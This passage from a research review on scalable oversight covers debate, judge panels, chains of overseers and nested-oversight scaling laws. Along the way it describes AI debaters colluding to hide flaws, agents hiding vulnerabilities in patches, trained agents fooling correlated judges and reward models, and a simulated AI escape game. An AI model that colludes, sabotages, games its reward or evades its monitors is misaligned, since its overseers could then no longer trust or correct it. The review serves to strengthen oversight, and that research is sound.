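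*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that adding agents helped slightly on logic problems and that longer discussion had no clear effect. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports modest gains from more agents but declining accuracy with more rounds. *RedDebate* (2025) found fewer unsafe responses with five agents than with three, but the added agents were different models and may simply have been better.

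Studies disagree on the best number of agents for a debate. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites studies in which performance peaked at three or four agents, one in which it improved up to seven, and one in which it dropped significantly between five and ten. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) tested up to 80 agents and found that the outcome didn't stabilize as the group grew, and that agents who spoke later had more influence.

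Discussion can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) compared discussion with a majority vote on the agents' original answers and found that discussion always lowered accuracy on a test of common-sense questions. *M3MAD-Bench* examined 100 failed discussions and attributed 65% to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes. In another 17%, an agent had given the right answer, but the final selection missed it.

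These studies measure output quality rather than oversight quality, and they don't show what agents would learn if a judge's verdict were their reward. They therefore provide little evidence about the best number of opponents in an adversarial debate.

### Several critics against one answer

A simple model suggests how extra critics might change the incentive. Suppose that the judge rejects an answer whenever it accepts at least one objection. Each critic independently has a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer rejected and a 10% chance of getting a right answer rejected. With n critics, being right is worth

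(1 − 0.5ⁿ) − (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the critics have learned to fool the judge, so that each has a 30% chance of getting a right answer rejected.

| Critics | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Value of being right | Right answers rejected, manipulative critics | Value of being right, manipulative critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
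| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 0.56 | 51% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 0.60 | 66% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 0.56 | 83% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 0.35 | 97% | 0.03 |

In this example, the answerer's incentive to be right is strongest with three critics, or with two if the critics are manipulative. With ten manipulative critics, nearly every answer fails, so the answerer has almost nothing to learn from. The probabilities are invented, and a careful judge could weigh the objections together instead of giving each critic a veto. Critics built from one model would also tend to find the same faults, so as critics are added, the chance of a wrong answer getting past them would fall more slowly than the table suggests.

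### Collusion between debaters

Debate depends on the critic trying to win. Suppose an answerer hides a flaw in a program, and the critic notices it but doesn't point it out. The judge may then trust the answer more than if there had been no debate, because it appears to have survived criticism. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned AI systems could easily collude.

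Training discourages this silence because the critic would have received more reward for reporting the flaw. With two players, silence also can't increase their combined reward. If it raises r from 0.4 to 0.7, the answerer gains 0.3 and the critic loses 0.3. Irving and colleagues argue that, for this reason, remembering earlier debates doesn't change optimal play. Collusion therefore needs a motive outside the reward, such as a shared goal that the agents value more than winning. There may be no reward during deployment, in which case a critic loses nothing by staying silent. Kenton and colleagues suggest starting with models that aren't yet inclined to collude, training them to compete, and then sometimes running the full debate during deployment.

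Adding a critic changes these calculations. Suppose two critics share 1 − r equally, and r again rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when one of them stays silent. The answerer gains 0.3 and each critic loses 0.15, so the answerer and the silent critic together gain 0.15 at the other critic's expense.

Paying each critic the full 1 − r removes that joint profit but creates another. If the answerer deliberately gives a bad answer and r falls from 0.7 to 0.4, it loses 0.3 while the two critics gain 0.6 between them. In general, let the answerer receive ar and each of n critics receive b(1 − r). Colluding gains the answerer and one critic nothing only if a = b, and gains the whole group nothing only if a = nb. Both conditions can hold only when there is one critic.

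Such deals still need some way to share the profit, because an agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to accept a loss of 0.15. The danger is greater if the agents meet repeatedly and can return favours, or if their owners can pay one another.

Measurements of collusion come from settings other than debate. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language models that checked each other's work under a reward that favoured acceptance, so both could gain, unlike debaters. The pairs often kept accepting unverified work after learning that the reward had stopped. Clearing both agents' memories ended the collusion. A developer who runs repeated debates could therefore start each one with no record of earlier debates.

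In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of language models acting as competing sellers. The models set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds before stable collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | None within 1,000 |

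Three sellers raised prices more than two did, but collusion broke down with five. The comparison with debate is loose, because sellers can all profit from high prices and each can gain by undercutting the rest. Still, a single defector can also spoil collusion among critics, by reporting the fault.

If each critic had an independent 10% chance of reporting a fault that the others were hiding, at least one of ten critics would report it 65% of the time. Ten copies of one model might all make the same choice, leaving the chance close to 10%. Using different models could help, but doesn't guarantee it. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm prevented stable collusion, while pairing a large language model with a smaller one did not. In Cahyono's experiments, when an agent from a different model family replaced one colluder and the reward continued,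 the new pair usually colluded too.

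## Adding more overseers to one judgement

In debate, the judge hears an opponent's objections but still decides alone. A principal can instead ask several overseers to judge the same piece of work and take a vote. The benefit of each extra vote depends on how accurate the overseers are and how often they make the same mistake.

### If the overseers err independently

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which adds up to 78%. Larger panels do better still:

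| Judges | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 15 | 95% |

Under the Condorcet jury theorem (1785), if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as their number grows. If they are each right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. For example, three judges who are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority decision only 35% of the time.

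### The effective number of overseers

Now let any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Count each judge's error as 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of that number. The share of n judges who are wrong then has the variance

(v/n²) × [n + n(n − 1)ρ] = v × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent judges, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of overseers:

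m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Judges | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.5, sixteen judges are worth 1.9 independent ones. The same sixteen could each have inspected a different worker.

The formula gives the exact variance, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose two panels both have ρ = 0.5 and judges who are each right 70% of the time. In the first, the judges all copy a single verdict on half of the questions and err independently on the rest. A very large panel would be right 85% of the time. In the second, all the judges are right on 54% of the questions, but each is right only 35% of the time on the other 46%. The majority is usually wrong on these harder questions,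 so enlarging the panel lowers its accuracy from 70% towards 54%.

### How much language models err together

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Plain agreement is misleading, because two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them anyway. Their measure removes this expected agreement:

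κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version of κ uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Judges also favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

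*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI and SNLI, which of two explanations fits a story in AlphaNLI, and which of two responses is better in RewardBench. The last column shows simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

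| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the mean correlation was 0.39, and panels of five judges had 1.96 effective votes on average. Expanding the panel to nine added 0.22 effective votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. More sophisticated vote-counting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, excluding one unstable method that helped on RewardBench but hurt elsewhere.

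The comparison with the best judge understates the value of panels a little, since Kohli needed the answer key to identify that judge. On MNLI the average member was correct about 67.5% of the time, so a principal who couldn't tell the judges apart would still gain four or five percentage points from the vote. The answer key was a majority vote of 100 people, and some of the questions are ambiguous. But even on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

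Other panels give similar results:

- Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, credit 32 judges with 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when they count errors as right or wrong. Measures that compare the whole spread of the judges' answers with people's give between 2.3 and 6.5.
- *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, with gains that flatten at about three.
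- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) polled copies of one small Qwen model. Juries of one, three and five were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. Independent judges this weak would have got worse, falling to about 43% with five, so correlation protected this jury as well as limiting it.

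Pairwise correlations can also hide how often every overseer is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls this rate β. No vote or choice among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time, and Chen proves that pairwise correlations don't determine β once there are three or more models. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. An estimate based on 17 problems is rough, but the prediction was too low, which would make the overseers seem more reliable than they are.

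### Does mixing model families help?

A principal might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing overseers from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two overseers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

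A modest gain in accuracy can reduce shared errors more than a sizeable gain in diversity. Suppose two overseers each accept 30% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 16.6% of false claims get past both overseers. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each overseer's error rate to 25% reduces it to 13.0%.

Their measurements on 15 open-weight models are consistent with this. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different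 families.

A principal can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give overseers pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". An overseer that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two overseers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The principal then knows that they share at least 6 errors. The check misses the other 4 because at least one overseer rejected the true claim, so its two answers don't contradict each other.

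### Experiments that add verifiers

Extra overseers look more useful in *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025). A model writes 16 answers to a question, several verifiers approve or reject each one, and the answer with the most approvals wins. The verifiers are ordinary language models with different instructions. One might check the arithmetic step by step, while another looks for logical gaps. Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and used a validation set to choose the best subset for each subject. The table gives accuracy on 300 competition mathematics problems.

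| Model that writes the answers | One answer, no verifier | Verifiers choose from 16 | Most common of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 52.7% | 66.0% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 64.7% | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.0% | 73.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 76.3% | 77.3% |

They also plotted accuracy against the number of verifiers, averaging over all subsets of each size. The curves usually rise and then flatten, though some dip first. Total gains are up to 10 points for large models and 20 for small ones. These totals overstate the benefit of a panel over a single verifier, because each curve starts from one unchecked answer and so includes the first verifier's gain. For the two GPT models, picking the most common answer without any verifier worked slightly better on mathematics than using verifiers.

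Using different verifiers beat calling the best single verifier repeatedly in seven of eight comparisons. On general knowledge, the margins were only 0.4 to 2.3 points. On graduate-level science, where the test had just 100 questions, they ranged from a 6-point loss to an 8-point gain.

These results don't contradict Kohli's. Choosing the best of 16 answers requires a ranking, and a count of approvals gives a finer ranking than a single yes-or-no verdict, even when the verifiers' errors overlap. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen answers, though, and the model that wrote them had not been trained to get the verifiers' approval.

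### The selection bottleneck

Better selection matters more when the candidates differ. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe a team of workers who each produce one candidate, from which a selector picks. If O is the expected quality of the best candidate and M is the average quality, the expected quality of the chosen one is

Q = sO + (1 − s)M

Here s is the quality of the selector, which is 0 for a random choice and 1 for a selector that always finds the best option. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume the straight-line form for simplicity.

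Suppose three workers have an average quality of 60 and their best candidate is expected to score 75. A fourth, weaker worker raises the expected best to 77 but lowers the average to 57. Adding it changes Q by

2s − 3(1 − s) = 5s − 3

so it pays only if s is above 0.6. A good selector with s = 0.8 improves the result from 72 to 73, while a poor one with s = 0.4 lowers it from 66 to 65. Extra overseers can therefore make extra workers worthwhile, but only to the extent that they raise s. The formula also treats s as fixed, whereas a larger pool of candidates may contain more bad ones that appeal to the judges.

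Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of three on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and creative writing. The table shows how often the team's output beat a single answer from Claude Opus, counting ties as half a win. In the first two rows, the judges that chose the output also scored it, so the last column gives results from judges that took no part in the choice.

| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
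|---|---|---|
| Three different models, judges choose | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Opus, judges choose | 51% | 50% |
| Three different models, workers vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three different models, one model blends the answers | 18% | 31% |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but when independent judges do the scoring, the apparent advantage of a diverse team with a judge panel shrinks by about two-thirds, from 31 points above an even match to 11. Every team had three members, so the experiment doesn't test the model's prediction about adding a fourth.

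### Using overseers' scores as a brake

Voting treats overseers as judges of which work is best. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use them to decide when an agent should fall back on a safe default. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, requires an action a₀ that is known to be harmless, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. Each overseer i gives every possible action a score qᵢ(a). The penalty for an action is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of the default:

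Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and λ sets the level of caution. In this invented example, the choice shifts as λ rises:

| Action | Usefulness | Penalty | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rewrite | 1.0 | 0.7 | **1.0** | 0.3 | −1.1 |
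| Small fix | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | **0.4** | 0.0 |
| Safe default | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. But the penalty uses absolute differences, so it also applies to an action that they all consider better than the default.

Nobody has to guess the right λ. After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates

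λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

where α is the violation rate the principal will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 clean actions to undo the effect of one violation.

The guarantee follows from this rule. Above some level λ̄ (2 in the example), the default always wins and no violation can occur, so λ can never climb more than one step beyond λ̄. But λ keeps a running total of violations above the target rate, so that total is limited too. After T actions, starting from λ₀, the average loss is at most

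α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

For a target of 5%, with λ̄ = 2, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.3 and 300 actions, the limit is 7.6%. It approaches 5% as the number of actions grows. The limit is proven and holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

The guarantee holds even with bad overseers, as long as they give every other action at least a slightly different score from the default. But λ has to rise further before it stops harmful actions, and useful actions get blocked along the way. The guarantee also requires that someone finds out about each violation afterwards, which is a more demanding assumption. Delays and random errors in these reports do limited damage, but a consistent error shifts the limit by up to the size of the error. If a panel supplies the reports and all its members miss the same kind of violation, the method controls only the violations they notice.

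Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each issue, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each seeing the patch and four random files. With a 5% target, the system deployed a sabotaged patch in 5.0% of cases. It solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% for always taking the default. Without oversight, it solved 29.0%, but 55% of the deployed patches were sabotaged. Oversight therefore roughly halved the share of issues solved, whereas in a text-based adventure game, a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

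Another test varied the number of overseers, with GPT-5.4 as the agent and GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers. The table shows the share of deployed patches that were sabotaged.

| Overseers | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 10.8% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Most of the improvement came with the first five overseers. The update rule pushes the rate towards the target however good the overseers are, so the number of issues solved would be a better test of what extra overseers add. Overman and Bayati don't report that number for different panel sizes. They also note that the method controls a long-run rate, so it suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare catastrophes.

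### Training against a panel

The correlations above were measured on work that nobody had optimised to fool the judges. An agent in training effectively searches for whatever the panel rewards, including work it rewards because its members make the same mistake.

Suppose an agent is rewarded only when every judge approves its answer, and each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. An agent that tries wrong answers at random will fool a single judge after 5 tries on average. With three judges whose errors are independent, the average rises to 125 tries, and with ten it rises to almost ten million. But if all the judges accept the same 5% of wrong answers, the average never exceeds 20 tries, however many judges are added. Real training is more efficient than random search because it builds on partial successes. If the reward averages the judges' scores, it increases when the agent fools even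 one judge, which can help the agent learn to fool the rest.

Developers first met this problem with reward models, whose scores can keep rising in training after the quality of the work has begun to fall. One proposed remedy was an ensemble of reward models, which Lifshitz and colleagues describe as typically copies of one model trained on the same data with different random seeds. To be cautious, a developer can use the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward. If an output exploits a quirk of one copy and gets 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, its reward is then 0.3 instead of the average of 0.53. But if it exploits an error that all the copies share and gets 0.9 from each, its reward is still 0.9. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the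 start of pretraining than when they differed only in their final training.

Later work supports this. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Afrin and Shihab that averaging doesn't remove an error shared by all evaluators, and that the error can't be detected from their scores. In Zhou's experiment, described at the beginning, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted was only 8 percentage points higher than it would have been with independent judges. So most of the damage came from how easily the trained model fooled each judge, and only a small part came from correlation between the judges.

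Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models both accept. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training against a panel shifts the data similarly, because the agent's mistakes grow less like the ones the developer used to test the panel.

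## Chains of overseers

The overseers on a panel all look at the same work. A principal can instead arrange them in levels, so that each one supervises only the level below and has a smaller group to check. The two Claude models in Wu and colleagues' test never vouched for a log they hadn't opened when they had only four to check. With sixteen workers, a principal could therefore appoint four overseers, give each four logs, and read their four reports. Wu and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, and it leaves the principal with four overseers to supervise.

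Adding levels to a chain can also narrow the gap in ability between each overseer and the system it checks. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter language model improved more when it learned from a model of its own size than from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A chain with several small steps in ability might therefore work better than one with a single large step.

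### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed a chain of this kind in 2018. It is a form of amplification in which agents learn from rewards instead of copying answers:

1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on a task simple enough for her to judge alone.
2. A₁ helps her judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. It might summarise data for her or solve part of the problem.
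3. A reward model learns to predict her assisted judgements, and A₂ trains on the reward model's scores.
4. A₂ helps her judge A₃, and so on.

Suppose a user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel before giving each reward would take her far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each assistant's job is easier than writing the novel, and she can train the assistants with reward modelling too.

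As the chain grows, the user does less of the evaluation herself and relies more on agents she trained earlier. She also has to make sure the assistants cover everything she cares about. If none of them checks the pacing, the novelist can neglect it without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions.

The proposal leaves open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes in the next. If training could keep the errors small at every step, each agent's good behaviour would support the next one's, as in a proof by induction. The proposal does not prove that training can do this.

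### Control lost at each level

Economists had already studied how errors build up in human hierarchies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If this fraction is a at every level, then after m levels

control = aᵐ

With a = 0.9, 59% of the original intent survives five levels. If each manager has four subordinates, there are 1,024 workers at the bottom, who together produce as much as 605 fully controlled workers would. Another level would still raise total output, but each worker would contribute less and cost at least as much, so at some point the extra output is no longer worth the extra cost.

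Williamson took the idea from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a cat.

The formula assumes that nobody further down the chain corrects an error. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) defends this assumption on the grounds that a worker is unlikely to reconstruct an instruction that a manager has garbled. The argument is weaker for AI agents, since software can give every level an exact copy of the principal's instructions. But agents can still misinterpret the copy, or leave out a constraint when they split up the work, as the managers in Shen and colleagues' teams did.

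Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated messages passing back and forth between a boss and a worker. In their first version of the model, control never collapsed. They considered this result unrealistic and changed the model so that a poorly informed boss receives disproportionately worse information. Control then collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 periods, so the collapse depends on this assumption.

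*Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* reports a survey of 215 departments. Control over results passed through three levels with little loss, but control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. If AI agents are similar, a chain of overseers might pass on "the tests must pass" much better than "don't edit the tests".

### Choosing how many agents each overseer supervises

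A principal can reduce the loss by choosing the span of control, the number of subordinates per overseer. A wider span needs fewer levels but gives each overseer less time per subordinate. Suppose, for example, that control over each subordinate is e^(−s/40) for a span of s, and that there are 256 workers.

| Span | Levels below the principal | Control kept per level | Control that reaches the workers | Overseers, including the principal |
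|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 95% | 67% | 255 |
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 67% | 85 |
| 16 | 2 | 67% | 45% | 17 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |

Spans of two and four preserve the same amount of control, but a span of four needs a third as many overseers. The best span depends on how quickly control falls as the span widens, which nobody seems to have measured for AI overseers. Goubko and Mishin report in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that the best span is always above 2.71 in a more detailed model by the economist Yingyi Qian. They put the span in most real organisations at four to ten.

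Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that control need not decay at all. In their model, which Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, employees work because a superior may check on them and withhold pay for time they didn't work. Supervisors face the same rule, so an arrangement that works for one level can be repeated at the next. Suppose everyone works 90% of the time, and a full-time supervisor could handle ten subordinates. The firm gives each supervisor nine, which keeps the chance of a check the same. Workers five levels down then still work 90% of the time, rather than the 59% they would work if the loss compounded at each level. If supervising one level of workers earns the owner more than doing the work herself, she can keep adding levels and increase her profit without limit.

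The main question is whether a supervisor's shortcomings directly reduce the value of all the work done below them, as in Williamson's formula, or only make checks less frequent. In the second case, giving each supervisor fewer subordinates can make up for the shortcomings. Qian's model includes both effects, and reviewers disagree about the result. Mookherjee concludes that the losses can limit the firm's size, while Goubko and Mishin report that profit keeps rising as the firm grows.

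Calvo and Wellisz's result also depends on employees not knowing when they will be checked. If they know, they work only while someone is watching, so the owner's limited time limits the whole firm. An AI overseer that always opens the same few logs would create a similar problem. The model also assumes that supervisors report honestly. Mookherjee describes later work by Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes the supervisor to hide evidence. The principal can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing the evidence and by reducing what the worker gains from hiding it, but both measures can lower her profit.

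Economists still disagree about Calvo and Wellisz's result. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981, whereas Mookherjee cites later models in which it holds under more realistic assumptions. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* uses a model of social influence to show that ties between people at the same level can also limit the loss of control.

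### Nested oversight

These models concern effort and communication. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) instead models the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. It studies nested oversight, in which each system that passes its check becomes the next overseer.

They treat each level as a game and give both sides Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer wins with probability

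p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If the overseen system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins only 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one task, which may differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the task rating E depends on general ability g in three stages:

- E = E₁ when g is at most g₁, because the model is too weak to do the task
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
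- E = E₂ when g is at least g₂, because more ability no longer helps.

The slope α shows how much general ability helps with the task. In a simple counting game, the measured ratings roughly followed this pattern, with some deviations among weaker models.

Every level has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose both sides have a slope of 1, and n levels divide the gap equally. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and T the gap between their task ratings. The product becomes

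P(n) = [1 + 10^((T − D + D/n)/400)]^(−n)

For example, if the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability, but its rating at evading oversight only equals the first overseer's rating at catching it, then D = 400 and T = 0.

| Levels | General gap at each level | Success at each level | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
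| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |

A chain of two levels works best, because each further level adds more risk of failure than it removes by making the individual steps easier. Even with a tiny gap, the overseer at each level would win only 91% of the time, so a very long chain would almost certainly fail.

Stacking helps here because overseeing is easier than evading oversight. At equal general ability, the overseer is 400 points ahead at the task. Without that advantage, T would also be 400, and one level would succeed 9.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for two levels. Engels and colleagues prove that one level is always best when T = D and both slopes are 1.

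### What the estimates assume

Engels and colleagues measured ratings in four games and used them to estimate how well nested oversight would work. For a general gap of 400, with the best number of levels, they estimate these success rates:

| Game | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

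The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge that picks at random is right half the time. Success generally falls further as the gap grows. In debate, Mafia and the escape game, where the overseer's rating rises faster with general ability than its opponent's, extra levels become more useful as the gap grows. For backdoors, two levels are best over a limited range of gaps, and one level is best beyond that range.

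These estimates extrapolate from games with a single level of oversight. The general ability scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, so they partly measure what people like. The 14 models scored from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart, and the estimates for 400 points extend the fitted lines beyond that range. Engels and colleagues ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Current models are far more capable, and their ratings may not follow the same lines. The models acted against the overseer only because the researchers told them to.

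Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one level doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. In the two-level example, if both levels always succeeded or failed together, the chain would work 76% of the time instead of 57.7%. But an overseer could pass its own check with a subtle flaw that makes it worse at checking the next system, which would lower the chain's success rate.

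The formula also assumes that failures are never corrected. If someone notices and repairs half of all failures before the next level begins, success rises to 75% with one level, 77% with two and 73% with four. Two levels are still best, but correcting errors matters much more than the number of levels.

### Newer tests of chained supervision

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested several levels of critique. People answered exam questions, critiqued pairs of answers, then critiqued pairs of critiques, and so on, with each critic also giving their own answer. When people judged other people's work, accuracy on a mathematics exam rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels of critique. On an English exam, it rose from 49% to 67%. Much of the gain came from having more people work on each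 question. With about the same total effort, the best vote among lower-level answers or critiques reached 91% in mathematics and 63% in English.

The third level of critique didn't help when people judged AI work on harder questions. The table shows the accuracy of their answers.

| Exam and AI model | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
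| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Each exam has 64 questions, so the drops at the last level amount to only one to three questions. One possible reason for the drops is that AI models are notably weak at higher-order critiques, as Wen and colleagues found.

Critics at every level could see the original question and all the earlier work, so they could correct mistakes, whereas an instruction lost in Williamson's chain stays lost. This access also gave critics at higher levels more to read. The experiment varied the number of levels but did not use progressively stronger overseers.

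*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) did use progressively stronger models. The chain started with a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, which solved 6.9% of a set of chess puzzles. Its answers served as training data for a larger model, which then taught the next, up to one with 14 billion parameters. In some versions, a filter used the teacher's internal activations to predict which answers were right, and kept only those. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after training.

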